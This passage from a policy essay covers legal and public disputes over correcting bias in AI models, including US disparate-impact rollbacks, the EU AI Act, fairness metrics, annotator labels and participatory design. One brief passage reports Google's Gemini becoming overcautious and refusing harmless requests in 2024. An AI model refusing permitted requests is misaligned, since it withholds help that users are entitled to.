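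In *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), Bent accepted that race-aware constraints need a special justification but argued that existing law could supply one. In 1979 and 1987, the Supreme Court had allowed employers to adopt temporary affirmative action plans to correct a clear imbalance in jobs traditionally closed to a group, as long as the plans did not unduly burden others. Those precedents are still in force but look weaker since the Harvard ruling.

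Kim disputes the premise of this argument. In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), she points out that calling a correction affirmative action concedes that it discriminates against white people. In her view, some of the many choices developers make when they build a model can take account of race without discriminating against anyone, so those choices need no special defence.

Kim's argument works best when the developer is correcting a mistake it can identify. If the firm knows that its managers recorded suitable people in group B as unsuitable, fixing those labels removes discrimination from the data without giving group B a bonus. Massaging 72 labels in each group until the hiring rates match is much harder to defend legally as a correction, because the firm doesn't know whether the original labels were wrong.

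Scholars also disagree about when developers may correct a model. Kroll, Huey and colleagues argued in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) that Ricci gives developers a reason to build fairness in from the start, since changing an algorithm after seeing its results may be illegal. Kim replied in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that the ruling protects people who have already relied on a test, and doesn't stop a firm from auditing its model and changing it for future applicants. Kim's reading is better for anyone who needs to keep a correction working as the population changes, because monitoring is of little use if the firm isn't allowed to act on the results.

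### The retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which set out to end liability for disparate impact wherever the government can. It told the agencies that enforce civil rights law to give such cases low priority. According to *Trump's Executive Order*, a critique by The Leadership Conference, a coalition of civil rights groups, it also pushed them to drop pending cases and ask courts to lift settlements they had won. A president cannot repeal a statute, so job applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII themselves.

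Agencies have since repealed many of their own rules:

- The Justice Department published a final rule on 9 December 2025 that removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations, according to the National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*.
- The Transportation Department announced a similar repeal on 10 June 2026, as Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation* (2026) reported.
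- The Education Department followed in July 2026, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).
- The health department's final rule also came in 2026, and KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) analysed it on 9 October.

These repeals matter because enforcement of Title VI against disparate impact depended on the agencies. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue over disparate impact under Title VI. Under the new health rule, a hospital whose algorithm underestimates how ill Black patients are faces little legal risk under Title VI unless somebody intended that result.

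On 14 January 2026, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed removing its rules on discriminatory effects and leaving the courts to interpret the Fair Housing Act, the federal law against discrimination in housing and mortgages (HUD, 2026). It was still a proposal in mid-2026. Even if it becomes final, the Supreme Court's 2015 Inclusive Communities decision, which accepted disparate-impact claims under the Act, will remain in force.

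### New rules for lenders

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) went further. In a final rule of 22 April 2026, it removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, which it enforces under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. The test, part of the regulation since 1977, could make a neutral lending practice illegal if it hit one group harder without a good business reason. The rule, as the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* explains, also declared that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. It took effect on 21 July 2026.

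*CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a critical analysis by the National Consumer Law Center, reproduces the new official interpretation. Neutral criteria are still illegal if they act as proxies and the lender designed or applied them to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected attribute. If a lender uses a fairness constraint to make its model approve more members of one racial group, and the model does this through proxies such as postcodes, the lender might have to explain why that wasn't an intentional advantage. The rule may therefore make fairness constraints riskier while removing one of the main reasons to impose them.

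The rule also removed the clearest legal way to use group-specific standards in lending. Regulation B had long let lenders run "special purpose credit programs" for people who would probably not get a loan on ordinary terms, and lenders could define the eligible group by race or sex. For-profit lenders may no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define that group.

In *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), Consumer Finance Monitor welcomes the rule as a return to what the statute says and expects it to have the biggest effects in credit cards, personal loans and car finance. Mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and all lenders still face them under some state laws. Courts can also reject the CFPB's reading of the statute, since they have not had to defer to agencies' interpretations since 2024.

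Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington, DC, in May 2026. The National Urban League and a group of Massachusetts community developers sued in Massachusetts on 29 October. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents them with the Legal Defense Fund, announced the second suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

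### Colorado's AI law

In May 2024 Colorado became the first state to pass a broad law on high-risk AI. It required developers and users of such systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", including unintended disparate impact. The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but the legislature postponed it to 30 June.

Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block the law on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department (2026) joined the case on 24 April. The department argued that the law violated equal protection because it would have forced companies to consider race and sex to prevent unintended disparities, and because it exempted algorithms designed to increase diversity or redress historic discrimination. The exemption would have protected a developer who corrected a model in favour of a disadvantaged group, at least from liability under this law.

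No court had to decide the question. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the new law covers only automated tools used for "consequential decisions" and drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, a critical article by the privacy group EPIC, says it also drops the requirement for risk management programmes. According to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*, the state's attorney general had said he would not enforce the original law in the meantime, so neither version is in operation in December 2026.

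Federal pressure was only part of the reason. Polis had expressed reservations when he signed the first law, and state officials worried about its effects on innovation and competition. Robert Rodriguez, the senator who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that the original was "pretty aggressive" and that he may have been "a little bit ahead" of his time (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*).

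### The arguments for and against the change

The administration mainly argues that disparate-impact law causes the discrimination it is meant to prevent. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025) describes disparate impact as a theory that treats unequal outcomes as a sign of illegal discrimination and so requires organisations to rebalance outcomes by race. HUD similarly objects that its old rules presumed discrimination whenever outcomes differed.

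This overstates the law. The Supreme Court said in 2015 that a statistical gap is not enough and a claimant must identify a policy that causes it. Employers and lenders can also justify the policy. But the argument about incentives is stronger, because a firm that fears a lawsuit may find it cheaper to equalise its acceptance rates than to find out what caused the gap.

New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule on 15 December 2025, and the Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it on 3 September 2026. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports the association's claim that people suing a lender could rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, and would not have to show a large gap between groups. The association also says that lenders would have to prove that no less discriminatory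 policy would work. It argues that their surest defence would then be to consider race, which federal law forbids. No judge had ruled on these claims when the suit was reported.

The CFPB makes the narrower argument that the text of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for an effects test. The National Consumer Law Center replies that regulators and courts had for 50 years read the Act to include one, and that Congress amended the Act several times without objecting. It adds that the Act uses much the same wording as the employment law the Supreme Court interpreted in Griggs.

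The critics' best argument about machine learning is that a test of intent fits models badly. Nobody seems to have meant the health algorithm to underestimate Black patients' needs, for example. If only intentional discrimination is illegal, an organisation has less reason to look for such problems and may have less reason to search for a better model. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that developers can usually find several models that are about equally accurate but have different gaps between groups. Disparate-impact law gave firms a reason to look for the one with the smallest gap.

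### Have the norms changed, or only the government?

A correction that regulators encouraged in 2024 may attract their suspicion in 2026. The CFPB seems to have changed its policy because its leadership changed, not because of norm drift. It did not base its new reading on new evidence about lending, and it had taken the opposite view under three earlier administrations. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the agency received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, most of them opposed, though commenters are not a representative sample of the public.

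The longer history of court opinions is better evidence of a change in values than the executive order. Ricci, Scalia's warning and the Harvard ruling all came before the order, and each moved the law towards treating people without regard to race.

Several states, by contrast, are affirming or strengthening civil rights protections. Maryland wrote protections against discriminatory effects into its housing law in May 2026. On 17 September, 14 state attorneys general issued guidance stating that civil rights protections remain enforceable in areas including lending, employment and health care (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). A national lender may therefore need to look for disparities in New Jersey that federal regulators no longer ask about, and to fix them without doing anything those regulators would consider intentional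 discrimination.

### Training data under the EU's AI Act

The EU regulates the data themselves. Article 10 of its AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which include tools for recruiting staff and judging people's creditworthiness. Developers must document the data's origin, labelling and cleaning. They must examine the data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, especially where a system's outputs affect its future inputs. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors.

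Article 10 does not specify a fairness metric, give data correction priority over a constraint, or define an "error". If the hypothetical firm's file accurately records that a prejudiced manager rejected someone, the entry is correct about the decision but wrong about the person's suitability. The article does require developers to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure, so the firm would have to write down whether "hired" means "suitable" or only "chosen by our managers".

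Checking for bias usually requires data on which groups people belong to, and European privacy law restricts the use of such data. The law treats ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation as "special categories" of personal data, but not sex or age. The AI Act's original Article 10 let developers of high-risk systems process these categories when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI moved this permission into a new Article 4a and extended it to other AI systems and to organisations that only use them. The amendments have been in force since 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

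The conditions remain strict. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the organisation must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not work. It must also limit re-use of the personal data, keep them secure and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

The duty to delete group data protects people's privacy but makes corrections harder to revise. US hospitals could restore Black patients' waiting time for kidney transplants only because they still knew each patient's race. A European firm that deletes its group data after correcting a model will have to collect new data when the population or the standard of fairness changes.

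The amendments also delayed Article 10. It was due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring and credit models, from 2 August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026). Europe's older discrimination laws apply to hiring and credit models in the meantime.

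### Metrics that preserve inequality

Those older laws distinguish direct from indirect discrimination, which roughly correspond to disparate treatment and disparate impact. In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell argue that the laws are meant to prevent new discrimination and, more ambitiously, to change society so that people have equal chances in practice, which lawyers call substantive equality.

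On this basis, Wachter and colleagues divide fairness metrics into two kinds. "Bias-preserving" metrics, such as equal opportunity and equalized odds, use the recorded outcomes as their standard, so a model can satisfy them by reproducing those outcomes perfectly. "Bias-transforming" metrics, such as demographic parity, can require a model to depart from the records. A model that exactly copied the hypothetical firm's old decisions would pass a bias-preserving test but fail a bias-transforming one.

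Their main example is the algorithm that predicted A-level grades in England in 2020, when the pandemic stopped pupils from sitting exams. It adjusted grades to match each school's past results, so strong pupils at weak schools got lower marks than they deserved. This disproportionately affected pupils from ethnic minorities and poorer families. After protests, the authorities used teachers' predictions instead. This removed the caps on individual pupils' marks but did not address the inequality that had held some schools back.

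Wachter and colleagues recommend bias-transforming metrics for decisions about people. They claim that an organisation that chooses a bias-preserving metric may have to justify the resulting disparities, though not that such metrics are always illegal. An employer, for example, would then have to explain why its old hiring records should be the standard.

The names of the two categories can mislead, though. In some of Blum and Stangl's cases, imposing equal opportunity, a "bias-preserving" metric, recovers the right rule from biased records, while imposing demographic parity does not. The classification is based on whether a model that perfectly reproduced the records would satisfy the metric, and it does not predict what happens when a developer imposes the metric on an imperfect model.

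European courts also limit how a firm may pursue substantive equality. In Kalanke (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a German rule that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. Two years later, in Marschall, it accepted a similar rule that let employers make exceptions for individual men. In Abrahamsson (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that preferred less qualified candidates. Under these decisions, a firm that used a lower cut-off for women without reviewing candidates individually would probably be acting unlawfully, even if it had chosen demographic parity for the reasons that Wachter and colleagues give.

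## Who else decides which corrections are acceptable?

The law leaves open many choices about corrections, such as which fairness metric to use and how wide a gap to allow. Developers, paid annotators, companies' policy staff and large customers usually make these choices, and the people whom the model is used to judge rarely have a say.

### Developers' defaults

Researchers have proposed 109 fairness metrics, and more than 20 are in wide use (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2025, *I think this is fair*). Developers tend to pick one that is popular and easy to compute, or that their organisation has used before, and apply it to every protected attribute. To limit the disparity between groups, they often borrow the four-fifths guideline or a maximum gap of 10 percentage points.

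These two defaults can give different results. The hypothetical firm could fill its 380 places by accepting 42% of group A and 32% of group B. The 10-point gap is just within the second limit, but group B's rate is only 76% of group A's, so the firm would fail the four-fifths test.

### Annotators' labels

Developers of content filters and language models also depend on annotators, who label examples as offensive or harmless, for instance. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined HateXplain, a collection of social media posts that annotators had labelled hateful, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed about 48.7% of the 15,383 posts in the training set. For 405 of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, they disagreed only about whether the post was hateful or merely offensive.

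Most datasets merge the annotators' labels into one. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counted 48 that used a simple majority vote and nine that discarded disputed posts. Majority voting reduces a minority's influence. If 20% of annotators hold a view and each post is labeled by three annotators, those with that view will outvote the others on only 10% of posts. With five annotators per post, the figure falls to 6%, so adding annotators to each post makes the problem worse.

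Annotators' backgrounds can affect their labels. *ModelCitizens* (2025) compared toxicity ratings from members of the group a post targeted with ratings from outsiders, and found statistically significant differences. For posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women, outsiders gave higher toxicity ratings than members of those groups did. A filter trained on outsiders' labels could therefore delete speech that those groups consider harmless, as C4's list of banned words did.

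Still, a person's background is an unreliable guide to their opinion. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found that demographics helped a lot in predicting people's ratings of conversations between doctors and patients, but only a little in predicting safety ratings. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of this research, reports that moral values affect judgments of offensiveness more than geography or culture does. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) adds that comparing insiders with outsiders misses the variety of views within each group. A single annotator therefore can't represent a whole group.

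A developer who keeps every individual label can at least combine them under a different rule later. To give a group's own members more weight, the developer also needs to know who the annotators were, and more than half of the datasets in the *Web(er) of Hate* survey don't include this information.

### A company's correction that the public rejected

Companies also write rules for how their models should behave, and the public may notice a rule only when it goes wrong. In February 2024, users of Google's chatbot Gemini asked for pictures of historical figures and got racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War and American Founding Fathers who were not white. Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate images of people on 22 February.

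The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained the mistake on the company's blog. Google had tuned the model to show a range of people, so that someone who asked for pictures of football players wouldn't see only one ethnicity. It had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google began to restore the feature in late August 2024, at first for paying users.

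The correction worked much like a demographic parity target applied regardless of context. When a user requests "a doctor", a developer has to choose some mix of people because there is no single correct answer. But the correction also overrode the historical answer when users requested a German soldier in 1943.

The episode is good evidence that people will reject a correction that produces obvious falsehoods. It is weaker evidence of what they think of varied pictures of doctors, because the best-known examples were historical and the people who complained were not a representative sample.

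### A government customer's terms

The same pictures later influenced federal policy. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which cites a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means that models must be accurate and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

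The order's main example of an ideology is diversity, equity and inclusion, which it says includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". A developer who makes a model portray men and women as doctors equally often could therefore break the terms. Disclosing the rule, for example by publishing the model's standing instructions, may be enough to comply. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke the terms and did not fix the problem, the vendor has to pay for removing the model.

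The Office of Management and Budget issued detailed instructions on 11 December 2025 and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, model documentation, guidance for users and a way to report answers that break the principles. The instructions set no numerical test of neutrality, so much depends on how each agency interprets them.

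A company can refuse these terms and sell to other customers. But training a separate model for one customer is expensive, so the terms may also affect the models other customers get. The order's idea of neutrality is also disputed. Its list of objectionable concepts includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism", but the case for correcting biased records often rests on evidence of both. Supporters of the order can reply that a government's software should be neutral on such questions, and that nobody elected the company staff who wrote the earlier rules.

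### What do people consider fair?

An early experiment suggested that most people favour demographic parity. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, showed participants ten invented people, their true outcomes and the predictions of two models, and asked which model was more discriminatory. After up to 20 questions, the researchers worked out which of four definitions of fairness best fitted each participant's answers. Demographic parity best fitted the answers of 80 of the 100 people who judged predictions of crime and 73 of the 100 who judged predictions of skin cancer.

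Luo and colleagues got a very different result when they explained eight fairness metrics to 26 people without AI expertise and asked them to choose metrics and tolerances for a credit-scoring model. Nobody chose demographic parity. The most popular choice was counterfactual fairness, which here meant that a person's result should stay the same if only the attribute in question changed. A model can pass that test while relying heavily on proxies for that attribute. Twenty of the 26 participants chose different metrics for different attributes.

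Differences in method probably explain much of the disagreement. Comparing pictures of two models' predictions makes the groups' totals easy to see, while choosing from written definitions prompts people to think about how a bank should treat an individual. Also, 26 people are too few to represent the public.

Luo's participants also wanted smaller gaps than developers usually accept. For equalized odds between foreign workers and others, they tolerated an average gap of 3.2%. But in the credit dataset, the smaller of those two groups has only four people with bad credit, so changing one decision moves its false positive rate by 25 points.

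Many people may have no firm view about fairness metrics. In *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, Yokota and Nakao (2025) asked 837 US crowdworkers to each make 20 choices between two job-matching models. About 89% fell into clusters with no clear preference on any of three fairness metrics. The other 92 people split into three clusters that disagreed, and only one, with 22 people, favoured equal acceptance rates. But some of the apparent indifference may be noise, because Yokota and Nakao estimated seven preferences per person from 20 answers, and the two models differed on only two of the ten applicants in each question.

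Context matters too. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, surveyed 85 people, mostly with some technical background, about a system that detects cancer in patients of two races. In one question, a model trained only on race A was 88% accurate and a model trained only on race B was 78% accurate. Participants rated the fairness of three possible joint models:

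| Joint model | Accuracy, race A | Accuracy, race B |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the higher level | 88% | 88% |
| Both at the average | 83% | 83% |
| Difference preserved | 88% | 78% |

When the separate models for each race were equally accurate, participants preferred joint models that were also equally accurate for both races. When the separate models differed in accuracy, participants gave the highest average rating to the joint model that preserved the difference. Their preference for it over the equally accurate joint model was statistically weak, but still surprising, because the equally accurate model would detect more cancer in race B without detecting less in race A. Participants were less inclined to accept the difference when the race with higher accuracy also had more training data, which suggests that they cared about what caused the difference.

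Tong and colleagues think people used the separate models' results as a reference point. If so, a developer can influence how people judge a correction by choosing which figures to show them first.

People's opinions of a correction differ most by politics and race when it openly favours one group. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025), in *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, ran two experiments with 1,193 US participants, one on hiring and one on bail. Some participants read about an algorithm that treated every group alike. Others read about one that favoured either historically marginalised or historically privileged groups when people had similar records.

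Participants of all political views and races liked the algorithm that treated everyone alike and disliked the one that favoured the privileged. In hiring, liberals rated the algorithm that favoured marginalised groups about as highly as the equal one, while conservatives rated it about as badly as the one that favoured the privileged. In bail decisions, the clearer divide was racial, with non-white participants rating the algorithm that favoured marginalised groups as fairer than white participants did. Some participants first read that hiring or bail decisions had long been unjust to certain groups, but this made no detectable difference to their ratings.

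None of these participants stood to gain or lose from their answers. Tong and colleagues cite research in which people rated an algorithm as fairer when it decided in their favour. *The Fairness Fair* (Hosseini, 2024) describes studies in which people considered an outcome fairer if they had some control over it.

### Food donations: letting models vote

Some researchers have given people that control. The charity 412 Food Rescue in Pittsburgh sends volunteers to carry surplus food from donors to organisations such as food pantries. A dispatcher must choose a recipient for each donation, and the nearest one may not be the one that needs it most. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, in *WeBuildAI*, describe how the people involved designed an algorithm for this choice over the course of a year:

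1. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and the charity's staff took part. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017), which set out an earlier version of the method, put the number of voters at a few dozen.
2. Each participant built a model of their own views. They could choose between pairs of possible recipients and let a learning algorithm infer their priorities, or score factors such as distance and poverty directly.
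3. When a donation arrives, each person's model ranks the possible recipients.
4. The system combines the rankings by the Borda rule, which gives a recipient one point for every alternative ranked below it, and adds up the points.
5. The dispatcher sees the recommendations with an explanation and makes the decision.

The Borda rule favours compromise. Suppose three models rank pantry X first, Y second and Z third, while two rank Y first, Z second and X third. Most of the models rank X first, but X gets 6 points, Y gets 7 and Z gets 2, so the system recommends Y, which no model ranked last.

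On past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than human dispatchers had, without making deliveries less efficient. Building the models also revealed inconsistencies in how the charity's managers made decisions. Participants trusted the algorithm and considered it fair, although Hosseini's point about control suggests they might have felt the same about many algorithms they had helped to build. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that how people build their models may influence the beliefs they express.

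### A chatbot's rules: asking a thousand people

Public input can also shape a language model's written principles. In constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, a model learns to judge its own answers against a list of principles called a constitution. Anthropic's staff normally write the list, but in 2023 the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked the public to write one.

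According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), about 1,000 Americans took part, a sample meant to be roughly representative by age, gender, income and region. They used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. They proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person, so most people judged only a small part of the list.

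Polis sorted the participants into two groups that tended to vote differently. The researchers then looked for statements that both groups supported, using a score that is roughly

consensus = share of group 1 that agrees × share of group 2 that agrees

Suppose the first group has 800 people and the second has 200. If 95% of the first group and 30% of the second agree with a rule, 82% of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.29. A rule that 75% of each group supports has less support overall but scores 0.56. The method therefore stops a large group from simply outvoting a small one. It also tends to leave out questions the groups disagree about, such as whether a chatbot should put the common good above individual liberty.

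The researchers removed duplicates, merged similar statements and rewrote them in the form training required. About half of the ideas in the resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, trained one model on each constitution and compared the models. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, such as race, age and disability, and did equally well in language and mathematics. On contentious topics, it was more likely to reframe the question positively than to refuse to answer. This was a research model, but when Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability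 rights.

### Whose judgment should count?

Experts can show that two demands conflict, or that a tolerance of 3.2% is meaningless for a group of four, but their training doesn't equip them to judge whose mistakes matter most.

The people a model affects often know about harms that its developers haven't measured. In *Participatory AI Begin with the Most Affected People*, Young argues that their input directs technology towards real problems. Lee and colleagues describe how Boston officials tried to reduce racial disparities by using software to set school start times. The officials overlooked other things that mattered to the community. People objected, and the city never adopted the schedule. But the people affected also have their own interests, and some of them would lose places under a correction.

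A majority vote prevents a small interested group from deciding for everyone. But if Yokota and Nakao's estimates are right, a simple vote among their participants might give fairness metrics no weight, because most people had no preference and the rest disagreed.

Elected bodies have the strongest claim to make binding rules, since voters can remove them. A law debated by a legislature has a stronger claim than an executive order, which one person can sign and a successor can revoke. But no legislature can choose a fairness metric for every model.

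Legislatures could sensibly set the limits, people on both sides of a correction could help choose the metric within those limits, and experts could check that the choice is achievable. People would still disagree, but Leibo and colleagues argue that societies work despite conflicts that no argument can remove, because they have accepted ways of resolving them. They are suspicious of attempts to align AI with a single set of values, since one group may end up imposing its values on others.

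The process also affects whether people accept the result. In *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can satisfy its fairness metric and still seem unjust if people get no adequate explanation or cannot contest a decision. They have not yet tested their framework.

### Is participation slow, unrepresentative or symbolic?

WeBuildAI took a year for one charity, and most firms would not wait that long to correct a hiring model. But once participants have built their models, the charity can use them to vote on every new donation without another meeting. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests using the same voting rule for AI systems assembled from many people's models, though its researchers kept central control of the systems they tested. *EARN Fairness* (2024) offers a less demanding method, in which people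 without AI expertise learn about the metrics, state their preferences and negotiate a shared choice.

Few participatory projects are representative. A few dozen volunteers and charity workers can't speak for everyone who needs food, though they should be compared with the handful of developers who would otherwise decide. A larger random sample helps, but people who decline to take part may be objecting to the project. *Power to the People?* (2022) treats abstention as a form of participation.

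The charge that participation is symbolic is harder to answer. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) criticises current practice as a mixture of methods without shared principles or accountability. *The Right to AI* (2025), which favours participation, warns that repeated consultations without tangible results tire people out. Anthropic's exercise is open to this criticism because a thousand people's work changed a research model considerably but contributed only one principle to the released models. An organisation can reduce the problem by promising in advance which decisions the result will bind and publishing its reasons whenever it departs from that result.

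### How often should a decision be reopened?

A firm should check often whether its model still meets the chosen standard, but reconsider the standard less often. Ten of Luo's 26 participants changed their priorities during a single session, so a shift in one survey is a poor reason to change a metric. Frequent consultation would also cause the fatigue that *The Right to AI* describes and give the most persistent side an advantage.

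Never reopening the decision would be worse, because the first participants' views would still apply to people who had no part in choosing them. WeBuildAI has this weakness, since each participant's model keeps voting after that person has changed their mind or left.

There is little evidence on the best interval between reviews. The firm could schedule one every three years, for instance, and agree in advance what would trigger an earlier review, such as a new law, evidence that the labels are wrong, or figures showing harm to a group that nobody had measured. Anyone should be able to submit such evidence, because a small minority may never get a hearing if it must first win majority support.
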